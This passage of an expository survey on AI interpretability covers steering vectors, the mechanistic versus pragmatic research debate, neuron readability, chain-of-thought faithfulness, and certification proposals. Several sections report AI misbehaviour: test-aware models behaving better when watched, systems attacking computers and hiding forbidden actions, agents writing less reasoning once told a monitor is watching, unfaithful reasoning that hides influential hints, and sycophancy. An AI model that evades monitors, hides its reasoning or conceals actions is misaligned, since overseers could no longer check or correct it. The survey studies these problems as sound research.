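Once researchers have a direction for a concept, they can use it for steering, as Madsen and colleagues did with Steerling-8B, by adding a multiple of it to the activations:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The vector *v* gives the direction of the push, and *α* sets its strength. A negative *α* pushes away from the concept. The direction can be a probe's weights, a column from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or the difference between a model's activations on two prompts. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the engineers stop adding *v*.

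Anthropic used the last kind of direction when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving or harming people, had fallen to 0% on the company's existing tests. The model had also become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Researchers measured the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test and on one stating that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

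Nanda and colleagues report that this simple vector worked better than the alternatives, including sparse autoencoders. They also acknowledge that such a change in behaviour could be a side effect of the steering itself, which is hard to rule out. A large enough push in any direction produces activations unlike those that occurred in training. Researchers can check for this by adding random vectors of the same length and comparing the results.

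A direction that detects a concept well may be poor for steering the model's output. A probe for "this text is about medicine" may depend partly on formal vocabulary, because medical texts tend to be formal. It would still classify most texts correctly, but adding its weights to the activations could make the model's writing more formal instead of more medical. Steering changed how Sonnet 4.5 behaved in the tests, but this does not settle whether such tools can repair a model.

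### Full understanding or useful results

The ambitious programme in mechanistic interpretability aims to understand completely how neural networks work. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) presented resolving superposition as the foundation for larger goals. Two of the three best-known corporate teams have since turned towards more immediate goals.

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped treating the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim. They were disappointed with their progress, and most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters, such as long written reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments. They had also found it easy to fool themselves. For example, in the first half of 2024 they improved how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations,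 without learning whether this made the tools useful.

Their remedy is to choose a task whose measurable result tracks some larger safety goal. One such task is to find a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probes, and develop new ones only when those fail. They still regard full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might succeed, but want it judged by the same practical results.

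Gao, speaking personally rather than for OpenAI's interpretability team, replied a few days later with two reasons for continuing. One is that deep understanding makes problems easier to diagnose, much as a debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once while print statements reveal only a little with each run. The other is that future AI will probably be very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail. Gao also disputes that the ambitious programme lacks measurable goals. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's field can devise, so there is plenty of room for measurable improvement.

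One reader replied to Gao that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that practical tools may stop working once developers rely on them. If a company keeps changing its model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may still deceive in a way the probe misses. Better understanding might let the company correct the cause instead.

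Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to planning research around its expected impact. One pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The disagreement is largely about how long today's shortcuts will keep working. The Sonnet 4.5 case is a success for the pragmatic side, but it concerns only one model and doesn't settle Gao's argument, which is about future models.

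Anthropic's team, which did much to establish the ambitious programme, reported a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still studies how models think, but at different levels of abstraction, and no longer concentrates on breaking networks down into their parts.

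Lindsey bases the case for interpretability on recent models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The less developers can learn from what a model writes, the more they need to inspect its activations. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Finding the root cause of such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will shape a model's later behaviour.

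### Are single neurons readable after all?

While the large teams were lowering their aims, other researchers questioned the belief that neurons are unreadable. That belief was one of the main reasons full understanding had looked so hard, and it is largely why sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's substitute features exist. If neurons are readable, researchers can study the network itself and avoid the errors a second network adds.

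*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, an observation about what makes neurons fire, from superposition, which it treats as only one possible explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the field chose the wrong explanation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination back out.

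Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's unreadable last layer to flaws in the network's design and weak tools for interpreting it. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The smaller ones used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

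For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more tentative. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Some neurons that seem to have unrelated functions may have acquired them step by step. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single function.

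Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, but this test was easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

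Others had reached similar conclusions by different routes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's activations. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions when judged by its inputs, but it has a single function when judged by its output.

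Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also answer two other objections to studying neurons. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different parts of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure is compatible with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because it counts only unrelated concepts contributed at the same time. Someone who wants to know when a neuron will fire still has to describe all those inputs.

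In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and for steering. Neurons picked for detection usually did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons picked for steering worked about as well as trained methods.

A model with too many neurons can be hard to read even if each neuron is readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in one of them. Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% excludes a group of neurons that handles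 every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that group included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule.

Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, even if every description is correct. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to Gao and to Nanda and colleagues, proposes training AI assistants to do this work. An assistant would learn, for example, to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, or to find neurons that turn a behaviour on and off. In one version, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers people's questions using only that list. People could inspect the list behind each answer. They would still need to test the answers on the original model, because the assistant is itself a neural network.

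## Asking a language model to explain itself

Most people who want an explanation from a language model ask it why it gave an answer, rather than training probes or tracing circuits. Doctors did the same with MYCIN, which could print the rule it had used. A language model has no such rule to print, so it produces the explanation as it produces any other text. The explanation is often fluent and plausible, but only a test can show whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

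### Reasons written after an answer and before it

Some explanations are justifications, which the model writes after it has answered. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that writing a justification is another run of the model. That run doesn't examine the weights or activations that produced the first answer. In one example, New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was and that they could find it in two legal databases.

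Sarkar still thinks such text can be useful if the interface doesn't present it as an account of how the model works. Arguments for and against an answer can help a user evaluate it. Someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a model usually needs to know what the formula does, not how the network arrived at it.

A chain of thought is a series of steps the model writes before its answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, often in a separate space that users see only in part or not at all. Unlike a justification, a chain of thought can be part of the computation, because the model reads its earlier text as it writes. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two numbers to get 1,692.

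But the model can also do steps without writing them, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it internally identified Texas as the state containing Dallas, then gave Austin as the capital. Ordinary training rewards good answers, and a chain of thought can lead to a good answer without listing everything that influenced it. The model may even have settled on the answer before it starts writing the chain. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research on "reasoning theater", in which probes showed that models had settled on their answers early but kept writing reasoning.

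### Adding a cue that changes the answer

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced the standard test of faithfulness. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue that favours a particular answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue.

In one version of an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the prompt began with several solved examples in which the correct option was always A. In another, the user suggested a particular answer. Both cues made GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 more likely to choose the favoured option. The suggested answer had the larger effect, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy across 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36%. The models' chains of thought contained ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers reviewed 426 of these explanations and found only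 one that mentioned the cue.

Those models predate reasoning models, which Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two years later in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another placed the answer in the question's metadata. The researchers counted only cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those cases, the faithfulness score is 25%. They adjusted the score for changes that would have happened without the hint, because answers also vary from run to run.

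On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer than its faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Later tests of open models found higher rates of faithfulness and large differences between models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.9% and OLMo-3-7B-Think 56.9%. OLMo wrote about four times as much reasoning as GPT-OSS, and across all the models tested, length did not predict faithfulness. These scores don't show that models have improved since 2025, because the models and the tests differ. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that faithfulness also depends on where and how a prompt presents a cue.

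Users who read only the final answer see much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* examined 10,506 cases in which one of twelve open models had followed a misleading hint:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |

The figures are approximate because they come from a program that searched the text for words such as "professor", and a passage can contain the word without describing the professor's opinion as decisive. Still, the gap is too large to be a counting error. *Lie to Me* applied a similar word search to GPT-OSS-120B and found the hint in 93.0% of the chains of thought and in none of the final answers.

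### What the cue test leaves open

The cue test checks for only one influence, which researchers already know about. A model that mentions the professor may still leave out other influences, so a high score doesn't establish that the rest of the explanation is true. The meaning of a low score is also disputed. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argue that an explanation can be faithful but incomplete. A model may have worked through the steps it wrote before the hint settled the answer. Even then, the explanation is of little help to someone who needs to know about the hint.

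Planted hints may also make unfaithful reasoning look more common than it is. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it without hints, by asking pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. Some models answered yes to both and gave different reasons each time. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself in this way on 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned first, did so on 0.04%. This test misses some unfaithful reasoning, since a model can answer both questions consistently and still give false reasons.

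The same paper examined solutions to hard mathematics problems for steps that were plainly illogical but presented as sound. To test whether models could recognise such steps, the researchers had each model grade its own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged a step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed this fault. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also flagged a step in 40 of the 56 other solutions, and much of its success may therefore come from flagging most solutions.

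Other tests edit the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them, then had the model continue. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the text. The results varied widely from task to task, and on most tasks larger models depended less on what they had written. This test can't replace the cue test, because a model can depend on an argument that it wrote to fit a hint it never mentions.

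### An explanation or an imperfect window

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a language model's written reasoning should not be taken as an explanation of how it reached its answer. A network does many things in parallel, while text presents one step after another, so they expect written reasoning to omit or rearrange much of the computation. They also describe models that make a mistake in a written step and then reach the right answer without correcting it, which means the written steps don't show the calculation that produced the answer. About a quarter of the 1,000 papers they surveyed treated chain of thought as a way of interpreting models. They want researchers to check written reasons against the network's internal computation, for example with activation patching.

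Korbak, Balesni and colleagues take a more favourable view in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper. They agree that written reasoning is incomplete, but argue that on hard enough tasks a model has to use it. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps the network can do before it writes something. By writing down an intermediate result, the model can feed it back into the first layer and continue. If a task needs more steps than the layers allow, some of the computation has to go through the text, where people can read it.

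METR, an independent evaluator, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It replaced simple hints with clues so complicated that models could hardly use them without writing out their reasoning. The chains of thought then almost always showed the models using the clue. The low scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 may therefore be weak evidence about hard tasks, because a model can follow a hint like "the answer is A" without any reasoning.

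Much of this disagreement is about what people need the text for. A doctor who relies on the stated reason for a diagnosis needs that reason to be true, so a method that often omits the decisive factor isn't good enough. An investigator looking for signs of cheating across thousands of runs can learn a lot from the text even if it reveals cheating only some of the time. Barez and colleagues are right about the doctor, but their evidence does not rule out the investigator's use, which depends on models continuing to need written steps.

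### Reasoning that models no longer write down

In March 2026 there was still good reason to think models had difficulty manipulating their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models mostly failed when instructed to change how they wrote it. A model that can't shape its reasoning on request is less likely to be able to hide something in it.

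The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, wrote on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

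*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result on a broader set of tasks. It estimates that Astra, without written steps, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes on this measure by 2028.

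A day after AISI, Lindsey reported the same trend in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. These results indicate that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. A model once had to do part of the calculation for a 20-minute problem in its chain of thought, but writing it out may now be optional. The results don't show that any particular chain of thought is false, and tasks that take a person days are still far beyond the range of these estimates.

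AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when instructed to. They still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use. In an OpenAI test mentioned in the same report, agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching. A model's written reasoning therefore depends partly on what the model has been told about who will read it, not only on how it solves the task.

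OpenAI studied the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The paper found that models that are better at predicting text before any further training also reason better without written steps, and that some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can make it better at controlling what it writes, as can training on text from other models. Developers want most of these changes for other reasons, so the trend is unlikely to reverse by itself. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and co-wrote the 2025 position paper. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the position paper asked developers to report this kind of change, and that safety researchers were already saying in September that Astra reasoned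 less in visible text.

### Training models to give truthful explanations

Ordinary training doesn't reward faithful explanations, but developers could add training that does. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model for reasoning that helps a reader predict its output. They first tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less revealing, for example by compressing it or by teaching the model to get past a monitor, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. In models without such damage, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict.

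Reasoning can be informative without being faithful, though. If a chain of thought contains a confident argument for option B, a reader can predict very well that the model will answer B, even if the model chose B because of a hint that is missing from the argument.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models on the causes directly. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and recorded how its answers changed. From these records they wrote explanations. If the model had answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that removing the hint would change the answer to B. They then trained the model to give such explanations by minimising

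$$\mathcal L(M)=\mathbb E_{(q,e)}\bigl[-\log p_M(e\mid q)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

*M*₀ is the original model and *M* is the model being trained. The first term is small when *M* answers the question *q* about its behaviour with the recorded explanation *e*. The second term measures how far *M*'s ordinary answers *y* to inputs *x* have moved from *M*₀'s, and *λ* sets how strongly training penalizes that change.

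Training on the recorded explanations also changed some of the model's answers, so its explanations could be checked against both its old and new behaviour. Suppose the trained model now answers B with or without the hint. If it had only learned to imitate the recorded explanations, it would still give the old explanation, that removing the hint changes the answer. On new questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about moral judgements, where the cue was whether the prompt told a story in the first or third person, and 63% in a task about refusing requests, where the cue was the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this effect introspective coupling.

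When Guo and colleagues set *λ* to zero, coupling disappeared and the model's explanations fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. They suspected that coupling requires the training explanations to stay roughly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they rewrote the training explanations at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when at least 70% matched, but at 60% the model's explanations fitted neither its old behaviour nor its new behaviour. However, an experiment with different learning rates gave evidence against this account, so other factors probably matter too.

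The training explanations can come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's explanations with those recorded from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the questions. After training, Qwen still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

They also used activation patching to test whether explaining and answering share any computation. They copied activations from one question to another at many places in the network and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with *λ* at zero. This weakens Sarkar's argument that a self-explanation cannot reflect how a model reached its answer. The explanation comes from a separate run, but that run can reuse the computation that produces the answer.

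The model's explanations also stayed coupled to its behaviour after other training. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions without any explanations, and it then described its behaviour on those questions correctly 90.5% of the time. In another experiment, they mixed warm, empathetic conversations into the training data. Such conversations make models more inclined to agree with users, and the model's explanations reflected that change too. Developers could look for side effects of training by retraining such a model and then asking it how its behaviour has changed.

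Training a model to explain itself also alters the model. The trained Qwen gave the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint, on only about 80% of the questions. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue, and they leave open whether broader training would work as well. Every question named the cue and asked what would happen without it, but a rejected loan applicant asking why, or a developer looking for an unnoticed shortcut, doesn't know which cue to name.

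## Two proposals for reforming the field

A model that correctly reports that a hint changed its answer will still follow the next hint. People likewise read most explanations without changing the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that people often generate explanations and then discard them, and 38% of their survey respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work. In response, some researchers propose that the field stop explaining black boxes to users and have experts certify how the models behave. Others would keep explaining them but judge an explanation by what it lets people do.

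### Certifying behaviour instead of explaining it

Afroogh and colleagues, nearly fifty researchers from universities and companies, argue for certification. They object to post-hoc explanations meant to help users decide how much to trust a complicated model. They prefer readable models wherever these perform well enough.

Afroogh and colleagues' main argument is that explanations cannot be both truthful and useful to the people they are for. A faithful account of a large network has to describe an enormous calculation, which overwhelms the user. An account that the user can follow has to leave out or distort most of that calculation, and may give the user a false sense of understanding.

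They also argue that explaining a black box with a second model leads to an infinite regress. Unless the second model matches the black box perfectly, which would make the black box unnecessary, the relation between the two is opaque, so someone needs a third model to explain it, then a fourth, and so on. But the regress starts only if people can't check a model without building another one, and researchers have checked explanations without a third model. Craven and Shavlik measured how well TREPAN's tree matched its network by running both on the same patients. DeGrave and colleagues tested their saliency maps by swapping letters on X-rays.

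Afroogh and colleagues compare AI with acetaminophen (paracetamol). Researchers still don't fully understand how the drug works, but people have used it safely for decades because clinical trials showed that it works. In the same way, experts in a subject would test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Patients would rely on the system because they trust their doctors, just as they take prescriptions without studying pharmacology.

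The roadmap includes standard tests for each field, panels of expert reviewers, certificates that document performance under controlled conditions, and audits of accuracy in different settings. Experts would also help design the training data and give feedback during development. For AI agents, which choose their own tools as they work, Afroogh and colleagues want tamper-resistant logs and rules that software enforces while the agent runs. A log records what an agent did, while an explanation written afterwards is likely to simplify it.

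The proposal has the advantage of measuring what most patients care about. Someone deciding whether to accept a diagnosis learns more from the system's error rate on similar patients than from a heat map that may not reflect how the system reached the diagnosis.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the kinds of cases the experts tested. A system that fails on one patient in 1,000 has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 3,000 randomly chosen test cases without a failure, so a clean result is good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. It is much weaker evidence about unusual patients. If the test set contains three people with a rare condition, a system that fails on half of such patients still has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right.

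Tests can also miss a fault that doesn't make the output wrong. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish forces a choice of gender, and the translation is valid, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the masculine form because the sentence was about a doctor. Testers could find out by comparing translations for many professions, but only if they thought to check.

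In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively and encourage impulsive actions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that testing before release missed the problem, which was discovered through users' reports. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in making this point, and the case doesn't prove that its tools would have caught the fault. But the case does weaken the comparison with acetaminophen, because the drug is still the same molecule that went through the trials, while a company can change a chatbot overnight and leave its certificate out of date.

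Engineers can sometimes go beyond testing a traditional system and prove that it is safe, using mathematical models of how it responds to its inputs. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that nobody has adequate models of this kind for AI systems, which significantly limits how much confidence a certificate can give.

A certificate also does not help someone contest a decision. The Austrian phone customer would have learned nothing about her own case from proof that Dun & Bradstreet's credit scores were usually right.

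An explanation can be faithful without being complete, so the dilemma is weaker than it looks. For example, any radiologist can understand the finding about the swapped letters, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) acknowledges a tradeoff between faithfulness and simplicity but lists ways to reduce it, such as explaining one prediction at a time.

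*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) measured how much simpler an explanation can be if it gives up a little certainty. A strict explanation of an image classifier's answer is a set of pixels that guarantees the answer, whatever the other pixels show. The paper's explanations only have to make the answer very likely. On 50 images of handwritten digits, relaxing the guarantee slightly made the explanations much simpler. Tiny images of digits are an easy case, and the trade-off may be less favorable for large language models. Still, the result suggests that the choice between faithful and readable explanations is a matter of degree.

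Afroogh and colleagues would keep what they call model-centred interpretability. Developers would still use attribution, probes and activation patching to find failures, correct mistakes and steer models, as long as nobody presents the results to users as reasons why a prediction is true. Afroogh and colleagues also acknowledge that expert panels could slow the release of useful systems, share the biases of their discipline or fall under the control of powerful interests. On contested subjects, experts may disagree for legitimate reasons.

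Other researchers would use explanations as part of certification. *Explainable AI* (2026) calls explainability a core tool for certifying and auditing AI, partly because it can reveal behaviour that violates the laws of physics. An inspector who found such behaviour in a climate model could withhold the certificate even if the model scored well on tests. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, likewise treat verification, explanation and control as parts of one discipline.

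### Judging explanations by what they let people do

The rival proposal keeps explanations but sets a harder test for them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls research on understanding models actionable if its findings guide actions that serve a goal outside interpretability, such as a safer or more accurate model. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the findings. "Actionable" has a narrower meaning in research on recourse, where the loan applicant acts and the model stays the same.

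Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action. "This could inform safety research" scores low, and instructions that an engineer could follow score high. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. DeGrave and colleagues were fairly concrete in their COVID-19 study, because they recommended specific changes to the data and the training target, but they did not test those changes. Ribeiro and colleagues did better on validation, because they retrained their newsgroup classifier and measured the improvement.

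Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to stop "grading on a curve", their term for the common practice of comparing interpretability methods only with one another. If a developer could get the same result by rewording the prompt or by ordinary further training, the explanation has added nothing to the correction. In their view, researchers should also check that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact and works on other models and inputs.

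One reason so few methods pass such tests, according to Moshkovitz and colleagues, is that most never state what people may change in response to an explanation, who may change it, and within what limits. A developer may be free to alter the weights or the training data. A doctor may want to impose a rule, such as never recommending a certain drug to pregnant women, but have no authority to retrain the model. Both might receive the same heat map, and neither would know from it what to do next. Even a clear request, such as that a language model stop producing unsafe text, doesn't specify which numbers in the model should change. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that edits made without such a specification can break the model's behaviour elsewhere.

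The additive model of pneumonia deaths came closer, because an expert could edit its asthma term. Someone still had to decide who had the authority to do so.

Some researchers object to using actionability as the standard. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn with a story from the history of Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues for curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary, and one of their examples supports Bau. A 2021 paper described parts of a language model as a memory that stores content under keys. It recommended no action, so it would have scored low on both dimensions, yet it inspired later methods for editing facts in models. Actionability is therefore a better test of a line of research over several years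 than of a single new paper.

### From a doctor's objection to a permanent edit

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026) sets out a research agenda for a system that would let experts correct a model in their own words. Barez also co-authored the paper by Orgad and colleagues. The agenda is the most detailed account so far of what an actionable explanation might lead to.

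In the main example, a general practitioner asks a medical model whether a patient should have surgery, and then asks which biological factors it considered. A second model, the investigator, reads the medical model's activations and replies that the patient's heart condition and age mattered most, and hair colour and body mass index also counted. The doctor objects that hair colour should not matter and asks the system to remove its influence.

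The investigator learns from cases with known answers. For example, researchers might instruct the medical model to reply as Harry Potter, record its activations, and train the investigator to name the character from them. The investigator should therefore be most reliable about the kinds of properties its training covered.

A language model acting as an agent then looks for the features, neurons or circuits through which hair colour affected the recommendation, and tests what they do. In another of Barez's examples, a neuron that fires for a patient aged 72 might detect either age or medical risk. To find out which, the agent would run the model on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. If the agent removed a risk detector to correct an age bias, it would also remove sound medical judgement.

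The agent next tries several kinds of edit on cases set aside for the purpose and picks the one that removes the fault with the least damage. One option is to adjust the medical model's weights *θ* to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\log p_I\bigl(\text{No}\mid h_\theta(x),q\bigr)$$

Here *h*_θ(*x*) is the model's activations on the patient's record *x*, *q* is the question "Is hair colour influencing the decision?", and *p*_I is the probability the investigator assigns to an answer. The loss falls as the investigator assigns a higher probability to "no".

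If the doctor approves the choice, the system edits the model and then checks the result. It asks the investigator the question again, tests the recommendations on varied patients, and runs general benchmarks to look for side effects. It also looks for substitutes, since a model that no longer uses age might rely on date of birth instead. If the edit passes these checks, it becomes permanent.

The investigator's new answer is the weakest of these checks, because the edit was designed to produce it. The medical model might have stopped using hair colour, or might now encode it in a way the investigator misses. A more direct test would be to change only the hair colour in a set of records and see whether any recommendation changes.

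Barez also argues that a successful edit shows that the system found the right components. But success is informative only together with the check for side effects, because an edit that made the model recommend surgery to everyone would also end the influence of hair colour. The available tools are also a weak point. Lee and colleagues report that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. They assessed four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and found that none met all three scientific standards: claims should be refutable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour.

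### When one expert's correction is wrong for others

Hair colour is an easy case because no doctor would defend its use. In a harder example from Barez, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system's explanation is that the model gave too little weight to the flight. Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis and proposes steering the model to answer similar questions better. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which can kill. An edit that made the model suggest jet lag would put later patients with those symptoms at risk, and a general benchmark would reveal this only if it included such a case.

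The explanation in this example could be entirely faithful, in that the model really did ignore the flight, and the doctor could be right to object, but the requested correction would still be harmful. Making it permanent worsens the mistake, because a doctor who wrongly suspects jet lag endangers one patient at a time, whereas the edit would spread the same error to the patients of every doctor who uses the model.

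Barez acknowledges that experts may disagree and that two sound corrections may combine to create a new fault. The plan includes a permanent record of corrections. Barez imagines twenty experts each improving a separate copy of the model before someone combines their records. Until then, the separate copies would keep one doctor's error from spreading. A safer rule would treat each objection as a proposal, which other doctors review and developers test on past cases before it affects anyone else's patients. This would settle the question of authority, which Moshkovitz and colleagues find that most methods do not address.

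### What would settle the disagreement

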